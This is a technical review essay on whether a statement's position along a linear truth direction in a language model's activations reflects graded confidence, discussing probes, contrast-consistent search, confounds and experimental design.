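# Whether position along a linear truth direction encodes graded confidence

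## What a position along a truth direction could mean

A truth direction is a direction in a large language model's internal states along which true statements separate from false ones. To find one, researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of sentences labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They record the numbers the model computes for each sentence and look for the direction that best separates the true sentences from the false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found such directions in the LLaMA-2 models for simple statements about cities, the size of numbers and the meaning of Spanish words.

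Once a truth direction has been found, every statement has a position along it, including statements that nobody labelled. That position could measure confidence, with certainties far out at the ends and toss-ups in the middle. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) assume this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They treat the projection of a sentence's representation onto the direction as the model's degree of belief in the sentence, and then study how earlier sentences in a text change it. The assumption may be right, but a method can accurately separate true statements from false ones even if differences in position within each group mean nothing.

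Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish credence from a belief about a chance, which matters when choosing test sentences. "This fair coin will land heads" merits a credence of 0.5, while "The chance that this fair coin lands heads is one half" merits a credence close to 1 and so belongs with the plainly true sentences. Whether language models have credences is unsettled. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible but the evidence inconclusive. Here, confidence need only mean a stable quantity that is reflected in what a model answers and how consistently it gives those answers.

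### From a sentence to a number

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in current models. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how, in each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then reworks each token's vector separately. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector in the last layer. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark used the layer 15 activation for the statement's closing punctuation mark, where information about the whole sentence appears to collect.

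A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. If h is the activation and θ is the vector of weights, this sum is θ·h. When θ has length 1, the sum is called the projection, and it gives the statement's position along the direction θ. Most probes then compute a probe score between 0 and 1 by scaling and shifting the projection and applying the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

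There are two standard ways to choose θ. The simpler one averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and takes the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression works backwards from the scores. It adjusts the weights until the scores give the correct labels as high a probability as they can. Marks and Tegmark point out a drawback. Suppose the sentences also vary in some other respect, and the direction for that other feature is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression will tilt θ to escape the interference, which helps the sorting and moves θ off the direction that represents truth. The same tilt is available on purpose, by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of Σ, the matrix that records how the components of the activations vary together within each group:

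θ = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This is linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, it gives the same direction as logistic regression.

Both methods remain in use. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and got the highest accuracies from logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, with reasonable ones from the difference of means. The choice of method therefore matters little for sorting statements as true or false. It could matter a good deal for interpreting their positions, because two directions can agree on which side nearly every statement falls and still rank the statements on that side differently.

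### Positions and scores

Suppose that the projections of true statements follow a normal distribution with mean +2 and variance 1, that those of false statements follow one with mean −2 and variance 1, and that there are equally many of each. The odds that a statement at position x is true are the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at x. Taking logarithms,

log-odds = −(x − 2)²/2 + (x + 2)²/2 = 4x

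so the best possible probe score is σ(4x).

| Position x | Log-odds 4x | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.99999 |

Moving half a unit from the middle raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88, while moving from 2 to 3 raises it by less than 0.001. About 84 per cent of the true statements lie beyond position 1 and so score above 0.98. A histogram of scores would have spikes at 0 and 1, which might suggest that the model encodes truth as all or nothing, even though the positions of the same activations would form two broad bell curves. Scores clustered near 0 and 1 are therefore no evidence against evenly graded positions.

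The slope of 4 is the distance between the two means divided by the variance, so it depends on the training statements. If they had been easier to separate, with means at +3 and −3, the slope would be 6 and a statement at 0.5 would score 0.95 instead of 0.88.

Even a calibrated score may not measure a model's confidence. A calibrated score of 0.88 means that 88 per cent of the statements at that position are labelled true. A model with full confidence in every verdict, right or wrong, could produce the same score and the same two bell-shaped distributions if its projections spread out only because sentences differ in length and subject. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) take calibrated probe probabilities over three classes (true, false and neither) as the probabilities that a model assigns to statements. They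 then measure how often a belief survives when another claim that the model does not reject comes first. They report that the less stable beliefs moved more under conversational challenge in 83.3 per cent of their combinations of model and subject area. Because that comparison matches beliefs on their individual probability, it is evidence that stability is a separate quantity, but it does not establish whether the probabilities track confidence.

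Other work uses the projection itself. *Social Priors* (2026) fits one direction on the model Qwen3-32B, freezes it, and reports the raw positions of claims along it before and after further training. Raw positions are not compressed at the extremes, but their units still need an interpretation.

### What the position might follow

On the graded reading, the more confident the model is in a statement, the further along the truth direction the statement lies. Its position might rise in proportion to the model's credence or to the log-odds of that credence, but the reading requires neither. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, offers some theoretical support. In it, Chris Olah proposes that linear representations obey "intensity as scaling", meaning that a feature present more strongly is represented by a longer step in the same direction.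 If truth is such a feature and credence is its intensity, positions along the truth direction would be graded by confidence. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, since the intensity could be something other than credence.

Models can encode graded probabilities linearly in other settings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models on sequences from 40 artificial random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates it after every token. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations, with a much better fit than for shuffled or random targets. However, these probabilities are about the source of a sequence, so the result doesn't establish that models also linearly encode graded confidence in the truth of a statement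 such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

On the more modest two-cluster reading, statements fall into two groups, and position within a group reflects topic, phrasing and noise rather than confidence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. This description fits either reading, because a majority can be 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and the activation may or may not encode its size.

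On the separate-axis reading, the model encodes its uncertainty along directions other than the truth direction. This is intuitive because certainty and credence are different quantities. A model can be as certain that "Denver is in Vietnam" is false as it is that "Paris is in France" is true, yet its credence is near 0 in the first statement and near 1 in the second. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found nearly orthogonal directions for how likely a model's answer was to be correct and how confident the model claimed to be. Linear probes explained up to 55 per cent of the variance in the first and up to 85 per cent in the second. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses directions that change a model's judgements of how ambiguous an input is, though these may not be the only such representations.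 Neither paper studies a truth direction for statements, so they make the reading credible but don't confirm it. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a second truth probe that had to be orthogonal to the first still beat chance, so one projection may miss part of what the model encodes about truth.

Position could also reflect a quantity that only correlates with truth or confidence, such as text probability or familiarity. Text probability is the probability that the model assigns to a statement's words as a continuation of text. Familiarity is how likely the model is to have met the entity or the claim in training. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives estimates for statements about city locations. The mean probability of the tokens naming the statement's object was about 0.14 to 0.25 in true statements and much the same in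 false ones, but only about 0.02 in statements with synthetic names. A direction fitted on true and false statements about real cities could therefore partly track familiarity, and this would become noticeable only when the direction was applied to unfamiliar names. Activations do contain information about familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which studied a family of Polish models, separated famous from obscure real athletes almost perfectly by how dispersed the activations were (0.971 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance).

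Another candidate for Olah's "intensity" is salience, meaning how prominently a text raises the question of truth. An unhedged textbook assertion might sit far out along the direction because it is so plainly a factual claim, and a quiz format might push every statement outwards with no change in the evidence. The last candidate is the norm, the length of the activation vector. A projection equals the norm multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction, so a longer vector projects further out at the same angle.

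Three kinds of statement help to distinguish these readings: a coin-flip claim, such as "This fair coin will land heads"; an obscure fact, such as the year a small town opened its library, which is true but may be only weakly supported in the model; and a well-known fact, such as "Paris is in France."

| What the projection follows | Coin-flip claim | Obscure fact | Well-known fact |
|---|---|---|---|
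| Credence (graded reading) | Midway | On the true side, nearer the middle if support is weak | Far out on the true side |
| Group membership (two-cluster reading) | In either group, or off to one side of both for unrelated reasons | In the true group if the model sorts it correctly | Anywhere in the true group |
| Truth, with uncertainty elsewhere (separate-axis reading) | No fixed place; high on an uncertainty axis | In the true group if sorted correctly; raised on the uncertainty axis | In the true group; low on the uncertainty axis |
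| Text probability | Fairly high, with "heads" and "tails" alike | Low, because the words are hard to predict | High |
| Familiarity | Fairly high, since coins are familiar | Low | High |
| Salience | Near the middle if the text reads as a guess | Far out if the text asserts it flatly | Far out |
| Norm | Set by the angle, then stretched by vector length | The same | The same |

Comparing well-known facts with obscure ones is the easiest experiment to run, but it barely distinguishes graded confidence from text probability or familiarity. The coin example is a better test because its words are ordinary and the credence is not extreme. A falsehood about a famous thing is also a better test. For example, "Paris is in Germany" should be far out on the false side if position follows credence, but near "Paris is in France" if position follows the familiarity of the names. A midway position is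 still ambiguous, since it may reflect balanced evidence or no evidence.

### Averages and correlations that mislead

Averages can make two clusters look like a scale. Suppose the model places 90 per cent of easy true statements, 70 per cent of harder ones and 50 per cent of the hardest in the true group, centred on +2, and the rest in the false group, centred on −2. The average positions are then 1.6, 0.8 and 0. A plot of these averages would slope down steadily with difficulty, even though each statement belonged to one group or the other.

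Correlations have a similar weakness. In the small invented dataset below, stated confidence is the probability the model gives when asked how likely a statement is to be true.

| Label | Projection | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.85 |
| True | 1 | 0.95 |
| True | 3 | 0.85 |
| True | 3 | 0.95 |
| False | −1 | 0.05 |
| False | −1 | 0.15 |
| False | −3 | 0.05 |
| False | −3 | 0.15 |

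The correlation between projection and stated confidence is 0.89 over all eight statements, but exactly 0 within both the true group and the false group. The 0.89 comes entirely from the gap between the groups, which any working truth probe would produce. A correlation across a mixed set is therefore weak support for the view that position encodes graded confidence, unless it also holds within each group.

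A slope of zero within a group can also mislead. The true statements here have confidences between 0.85 and 0.95, a range so narrow that a little noise would hide a real slope. A zero slope counts against the idea that position encodes graded confidence only if confidence varies widely within the group.

### What a sound test needs

The test needs a measure of the model's confidence that does not come from the probe. Keeling and Street describe three. An experimenter can ask the model for a percentage. The experimenter can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 95 answers in 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the confidence is about 0.95. The third method is to prompt the model to answer "True" or "False" and use the probability of "True". Hofweber and colleagues refine this method by dividing the probability of assent by the total probability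 of assent or dissent. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the credence is 0.75. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.2, which covers evasions and other responses.

None of these measures is a gold standard. Keeling and Street warn that models could have credences that all three methods fail to track, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that their ratio captures only revealed belief, so it would fail for a model able to lie. The measures also disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts earlier findings in which a model's verbal confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later commit to an answer than of whether the answer was correct, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. It therefore seems wise to use at least two measures and check whether the projection follows each. Truth labels cannot replace these measures because models can be confidently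 wrong on questions built around common misconceptions, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes.

The token position where the experimenter reads the activation also matters. Marks and Tegmark found that when a prompt ends in "This statement is:", the activations at its end directly encode the answer the model is about to give. A projection taken there could match the output probabilities just because it is an early copy of them. Reading the activation at the end of the statement itself, without that added prompt, is safer.

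The statements have to cover the whole range of confidence. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand. Such statements suit the search for a direction but leave the middle of the scale nearly empty. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding claims that no model could reasonably hold a firm belief about, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". The analysis should also preserve the gradations in the data. *The Value Axis* (2026) studies a direction for being on the right track in a task. In one experiment, a model answered 455 competition mathematics questions and was asked 100 times for each whether its answer was correct. This gives a finely graded measure of confidence that is independent of the probe. The paper then splits the questions at 0.5 and reports an AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random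 positive case above a random negative one) above 0.75. The split counts confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same.

A test of graded confidence must use statements whose wording is matched across levels of confidence. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well short word sequences alone, without activations, predict the labels in Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and the result was close to chance on most of them. In one transfer to negated statements about Spanish words, wording alone reached an accuracy of 0.50, against 0.96 and 0.99 for the published probes. Although wording is a poor predictor of truth in most of these datasets, it could still predict confidence, since uncertain claims may well contain rarer words or more hedges. A test of grading should therefore run the same baseline with confidence as its target. Pairing each statement with its negation also helps. Schouten and colleagues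 combine the statement's score p⁺ and the negation's score p⁻ as ½(1 − p⁻ + p⁺), which cancels any shift that the subject matter adds equally to both. For example, scores of 0.9 for the statement and 0.2 for its negation give 0.85.

The direction should be fitted on data other than the statements being tested. A probe with thousands of weights can separate almost any two groups drawn from a few hundred sentences, so the positions of its own training sentences partly reflect the fitting. The experimenter also should not fit the direction to the confidence measure. A direction fitted that way would pick up confidence wherever it lies in the activation, so a success would be just as compatible with the separate-axis reading.

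Finally, the test has to control for the norm, or length, of each activation. At a cosine of 0.1, an activation of length 20 projects to 2 and one of length 30 projects to 3, a difference as large as the standard deviation within each group in the two-bell example. Dividing each projection by the norm removes this effect but may also remove signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Stolfo and colleagues on neurons in a model's final layers that regulate its expressed confidence by changing the scale at which it normalises its activations. If a model adjusts its confidence partly through activation length, a norm-corrected projection may understate the grading and a raw one may overstate it, so an experimenter should report both.

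## Simple true and false statements, and the rival of text probability

When Marks and Tegmark published their study in 2023, it was not clear that truth directions existed. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that one earlier set of truth probes failed on sentences containing the word "not", perhaps because the probes had picked up something that merely accompanied truth in their training sentences. Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner sentences and a wider range of tests. The LLaMA-2 models they tested are now several generations old, but researchers still use their sentences to find truth directions in newer models, so the limits of the original design still matter.

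### Sentences chosen to be easy

For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark used only cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries. They chose the wrong country for each false statement at random, in proportion to how often that country appears in the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" would not indicate whether a statement was true. The translation statements have the form "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and Marks removed ambiguous words by hand. The number comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark also used negated versions of the city and translation statements, statements joined by "and" or "or", and three less tidy collections from other researchers.

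They gave the models these statements without any question or instruction, and plotted the activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models (13B and 70B), the true and false statements of each curated dataset formed two visibly separate groups, even though the method for choosing the axes did not use the labels. The direction of separation sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

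The simple statements leave the middle of the scale nearly empty because Marks and Tegmark wanted to study how models represent truth without also testing how much they know. A model that knows where Paris is should have a credence near 0 or 1 in every statement about its location, so both the graded and the two-cluster readings predict two groups. The less tidy data had the same gap. From one collection that people had labeled true, false or neither, Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements that the raters unanimously called true or false, which removed many of the statements most likely to belong in the middle.

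The middle of the axis also has no special meaning in this design. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's average activation, and about half of the statements are true, so zero falls midway between the true and false groups regardless of what the model is unsure about. Equal distances along the axis need not mean equal differences in confidence either. Marks and Tegmark used a narrow range of numbers in their statements because an earlier 13B LLaMA model represented the sizes of numbers unevenly, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty. If models encode credence by position, the step from 0.5 to 0.6 could likewise differ in length from the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

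### Truth against text probability

"Paris is in France" is much more probable text than "Paris is in Vietnam", so a direction that separates the two could be tracking text probability instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the log probability that the 70B model gave it. The square of this correlation is the share of the variance in log probability that comes from the difference between the true and false groups. The rest is variance within each group.

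| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability | Share of variance within the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 28% |
| Translations | 0.95 | 10% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 60% |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 21% |

The sign changes because the word "not" reverses the truth of a statement but has little effect on the model's predictions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country.

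This reversal matters for the choice of training statements. Suppose that truth and text probability lie along two perpendicular directions, and that true city statements average +1 on both while false ones average −1 on both. The difference of means then points halfway between the two directions, and one extra unit of text probability moves a statement 0.71 units along it. If we add negated statements, where true ones average +1 on truth and −0.8 on text probability and false ones average −1 and +0.8, the difference of means turns almost to the truth direction, and the same extra unit moves a statement only 0.10 units. Both differences of means sort the city statements correctly, but along the one from city statements alone, a true statement about a much-discussed city would sit further out simply because its words are more predictable, which could easily be mistaken for confidence.

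Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text probability. They used an earlier 13B LLaMA model to generate 10,000 passages of ordinary text, and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were good at separating true from false translation statements, for which truth and probability nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text.

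That conclusion seems right, but it concerns the difference between the groups. The "likely" dataset only distinguishes whether a single final token was expected, which is a cruder measure than the probability of a whole statement. The correlations in the table are between text probability and the truth labels. The table doesn't correlate text probability with the projections within each group, although the city data have enough spread in log probability to do so.

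A model trained only to predict text might represent truth separately from text probability, because a statement's truth can help predict later text, while its probability depends on the text already there. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* builds a toy world in which each training example contains two claims that tend to be reliable or unreliable together. A model that can identify whether the first claim is true can predict the second one better. However, reliability is a yes-or-no variable in this toy world, so the argument does not require the model to encode degrees of it.

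Text probability can also affect how far apart the two groups are. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negations and translations into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on each version. On simple statements, the AUROC of a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from at least 0.96 as the wording became less probable. Improbable wording could push statements towards the middle even if the model's confidence is unchanged. The model could also be less confident about garbled statements, which would fit the graded reading. This second explanation is plausible because the model's own answers to a true-or-false question deteriorated even faster (a standardised slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe).

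### What happens when a statement is moved

A direction can separate true statements from false ones even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does, Marks and Tegmark changed its activations during processing and observed the effect on its answers. They gave the model two solved examples and then a new translation statement, followed by "This statement is:". They added a vector θ to the activations at the new statement's last word and closing punctuation if the statement was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. They scaled θ so that adding it would move the average false training statement to the position of the average true one on the probe's scale.

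They measured the outcome as PD, the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the change in PD as a fraction of the ordinary gap between true and false statements:

NIE = (PD of shifted false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

For example, if false statements average −0.6, true ones average +0.6, and the shift raises the false ones to +0.3, the NIE is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labelled the shifted false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. The formula for true statements is the same, with true and false swapped.

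| Direction found on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
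| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, especially since none of the directions was found using translation statements. The difference of means usually had a larger effect than logistic regression or contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, although the probes classified the translation statements about equally well.

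The NIE values do not show what intermediate positions mean, because every reported shift moves a statement the full distance between the group averages. If position encodes credence, the NIE should be close to 1 because such a shift takes the model from near-certain denial to near-certain assent. The NIE should also be close to 1 if position only records group membership, because the shift moves the statement from one group into the other. An NIE of 0.85 is an average and would be the same if 85 per cent of the statements switched completely and the rest did not move, so it does not mean that the model became 85 per cent confident.

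A better test would apply a quarter, a half and three quarters of the shift and plot the model's answer for each statement separately. A gradual rise would favour the graded reading, while a sudden jump would favour the two-cluster reading. A gradual rise would still need checking against statements the model is naturally uncertain about, because real sentences might never produce a half-shifted activation.

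The comparison of methods also mixes direction with distance. It follows from the scaling rule that the length of the shift is

|θ| = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| cos α

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false training statements and α is the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining them. For the difference of means, α is zero and the shift has its full length. Logistic regression tilts its direction, and at a tilt of 60 degrees the shift is only half as long. Some of the weak results for logistic regression in the 13B model may therefore come from a smaller push, which makes them poor evidence about the direction alone.

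Probes trained on likely and unlikely endings classified truth poorly overall, yet in the 13B model their difference-of-means direction changed the answers more than any logistic regression direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in the statements used for the test, but they list the result among their open questions. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help separate the two explanations, since pushing towards probable text and pushing towards truth should have opposite effects there. A strong effect on "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers is not enough to establish that a direction represents truth, let alone confidence in it.

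### Wording, layers and instructions

The wording-only baselines in *How High Is 0.6?* support the main finding of Marks and Tegmark but expose a problem with the number comparisons. Wording alone predicted the truth of "larger than" statements with 0.99 accuracy and of "smaller than" statements with 0.97. A classifier could do this by giving each number a weight according to its size, positive if it comes first and negative if it comes second. "Ninety-eight is larger than fifty-one" would then score far to the true side, and "Seventy-four is larger than seventy-three" close to the middle. These scores would reflect only the gap between the numbers, though they could be mistaken for graded confidence.

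Something like this may have happened in the 13B model. Its probe trained on "larger than" statements got only 7 per cent of the "smaller than" statements right, and the wording-only classifier got none right. The 70B model's probe got 55 per cent right. When the training set included both kinds of comparison, probes in both models labelled Spanish translations with 0.97 accuracy, against 0.49 for the wording-only classifier. These probes evidently use information about truth that the wording does not provide, but the positions of the number comparisons remain suspect.

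The direction's reliability also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other models. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on city statements separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated city statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked false negations above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. At such a layer, a position far out on the true side cannot mean high confidence, because a false statement like "Paris is not in France" may be there too.

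Asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction again. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two formats were almost perpendicular. Ending on a full stop instead of a colon gave much the same result, so the colon was not responsible. When they kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements, so the change seems to come when the model is about to reply. Asking for a stated confidence may therefore change the direction too, which is another reason to take the projection from the bare statement.

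Results for harder statements look more like grading. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17 per cent of the variance in activations for simple city statements. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, it accounted for about 1 per cent, and the true and false groups overlapped heavily. The model is presumably less sure of these answers, and if position encodes graded confidence, less certain statements should lie nearer the middle. But Poulis and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence, and the harder statements were also longer. Each kind of statement also had its own probe, so there was no common axis for comparing them.

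Vicidomini compared known facts with less familiar ones and found a similar decline. The AUROC of a single direction was 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts and 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, where the model correctly completed only 32 per cent of a sample of facts. The decline fits both readings. If the positions of true and false statements form bell curves with the same spread, the distance between their centres shrank from about 2.2 standard deviations to 1.15, as it would if uncertain statements moved inwards. But the AUROC would also be 0.79 if true and false statements formed two sharply separate groups, with none in between, and the model put 79 per cent of each kind in the right group. Distinguishing the two readings would require the distribution of individual positions.

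### Differences in projection as differences in belief

*Social Priors* uses a truth direction to test whether training has changed what a model believes. The experiment trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented articles about why people use AI assistants. One set attributes mostly helpful motives to users, and another attributes exploitative ones. The other two describe people pursuing legitimate goals of their own or just getting a task done. The experiment derived the truth direction from the original model, using Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements and their negations. After the extra training, the direction still separated true from false statements, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. In each trained model, claims from its own articles fell further towards the true side than claims from the other three sets.

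Text probability is a rival explanation because training on articles that repeat a claim makes its words more probable. Negating the claims tests this explanation. If the direction responded only to familiar words, a model's own claims should still score higher than the others after "not" is inserted, since nearly all the words are the same. Instead, negation lowered a model's own claims relative to the others in all 12 models where the test was possible. The direction therefore seems to track something closer to acceptance of the claim than to familiarity with its wording.

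A larger projection does not necessarily mean a stronger belief. The main results are averages over several phrasings and three training runs, and an average can rise because more phrasings move into the true group. The experimenter also may not know how strongly a model holds a belief that was trained into it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether such training has worked is much the same problem as finding out what an ordinary model believes.

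This kind of training could still test the graded reading well. In *Social Priors*, the models' stated beliefs shifted even when articles about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training text. An experimenter could train a series of models with increasing shares of such articles, ask each how probable the claim is, and compare the answers with the claim's projection onto the truth direction. The claim's wording would stay the same throughout, which removes one of the main weaknesses of comparing easy facts with obscure ones. However, text probability would probably rise with belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that direct reinforcement of a claim and consistency between documents did more to implant it than realistic documents did, and reinforcement also makes the claim's words more predictable. The test would therefore have to include the negated claim at every step.

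## A probe trained to give decisive answers

Unlike Marks and Tegmark's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a truth direction without labels. It trains a probe so that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and it penalises scores near 0.5. If a CCS probe gives "Paris is in France" a score of 0.99, the model may be confident that the statement is true, or the penalty may have pushed the score towards 1.

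*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find out what a model knows when its answers are unreliable. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and people cannot label questions they cannot answer. The difficulty with interpreting the scores comes from the training objective, so it would arise with any model, not only the older ones in that paper.

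### From questions to scores

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. The experimenter writes out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation at the last token of each version. One version is true and the other false, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which.

The two activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could respond to that difference alone, which would be useless. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

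h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ_yes and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ_no

A linear probe turns each result into a score, p = σ(θ·h̃ + b). Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The right-hand part is the confidence term. It squares the smaller of the two scores, so it is near zero only if at least one version gets a score near 0. Burns and colleagues need both terms because a probe that scored everything 0.5 would have a loss of zero with consistency alone, and so would a probe that scored everything 0 with confidence alone.

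Schouten and colleagues describe the consistency term geometrically, as favouring a plane that lies midway between a statement and its negation. If the statement is at position z and its negation at −z, their scores add up to 1 whether z is 0.1 or 10. Graded positions and two tight clusters therefore satisfy the consistency term equally well, and any preference for decisive scores comes mainly from the confidence term.

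After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), which counts as "Yes" above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction represents truth, so Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, adding a prefix of absurd answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. All these figures measure the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. Burns and colleagues leave the calibration of the scores, and questions without clear-cut answers, to future work.

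### What a coin flip costs

Consider the question "Will this fair coin land heads?" A well-informed model should have a credence of 0.5 in each answer. These are the losses for several possible pairs of scores:

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
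| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The correct scores, 0.5 and 0.5, have 25 times the loss of a firm prediction of either heads or tails. Even 0.4 and 0.4, which don't add up to 1, have a lower loss than 0.5 and 0.5. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the confidence term, which rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Their experiments use a version that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike.

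The penalty can leave some statements with middling scores, because all the pairs share one θ and one b. Burns and colleagues typically trained on about 600 questions per dataset. If 599 pairs score 0.9 and 0.1 and a single pair about a coin flip scores 0.5 and 0.5, the average loss rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0104. Turning θ to push the coin-flip scores apart could increase the loss if it moved the other pairs even slightly toward 0.5. However, a probe with more weights than training pairs can often shift one pair without disturbing the rest, so the penalty may still push a coin flip in the training set to an extreme. The penalty does not apply to a coin flip outside the training set, whose score depends only on where its activations fall along the direction learned from the training pairs.

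The penalty has more influence when many training questions have near-even odds. For a pair at positions z and −z, the confidence term falls at a rate of 2σ(−z)²σ(z) as z grows. This rate is 0.25 for a pair with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.018 for a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the undecided pair affects θ about 14 times as strongly. Training on many questions about coin flips would turn θ towards any feature that happened to separate "heads" from "tails".

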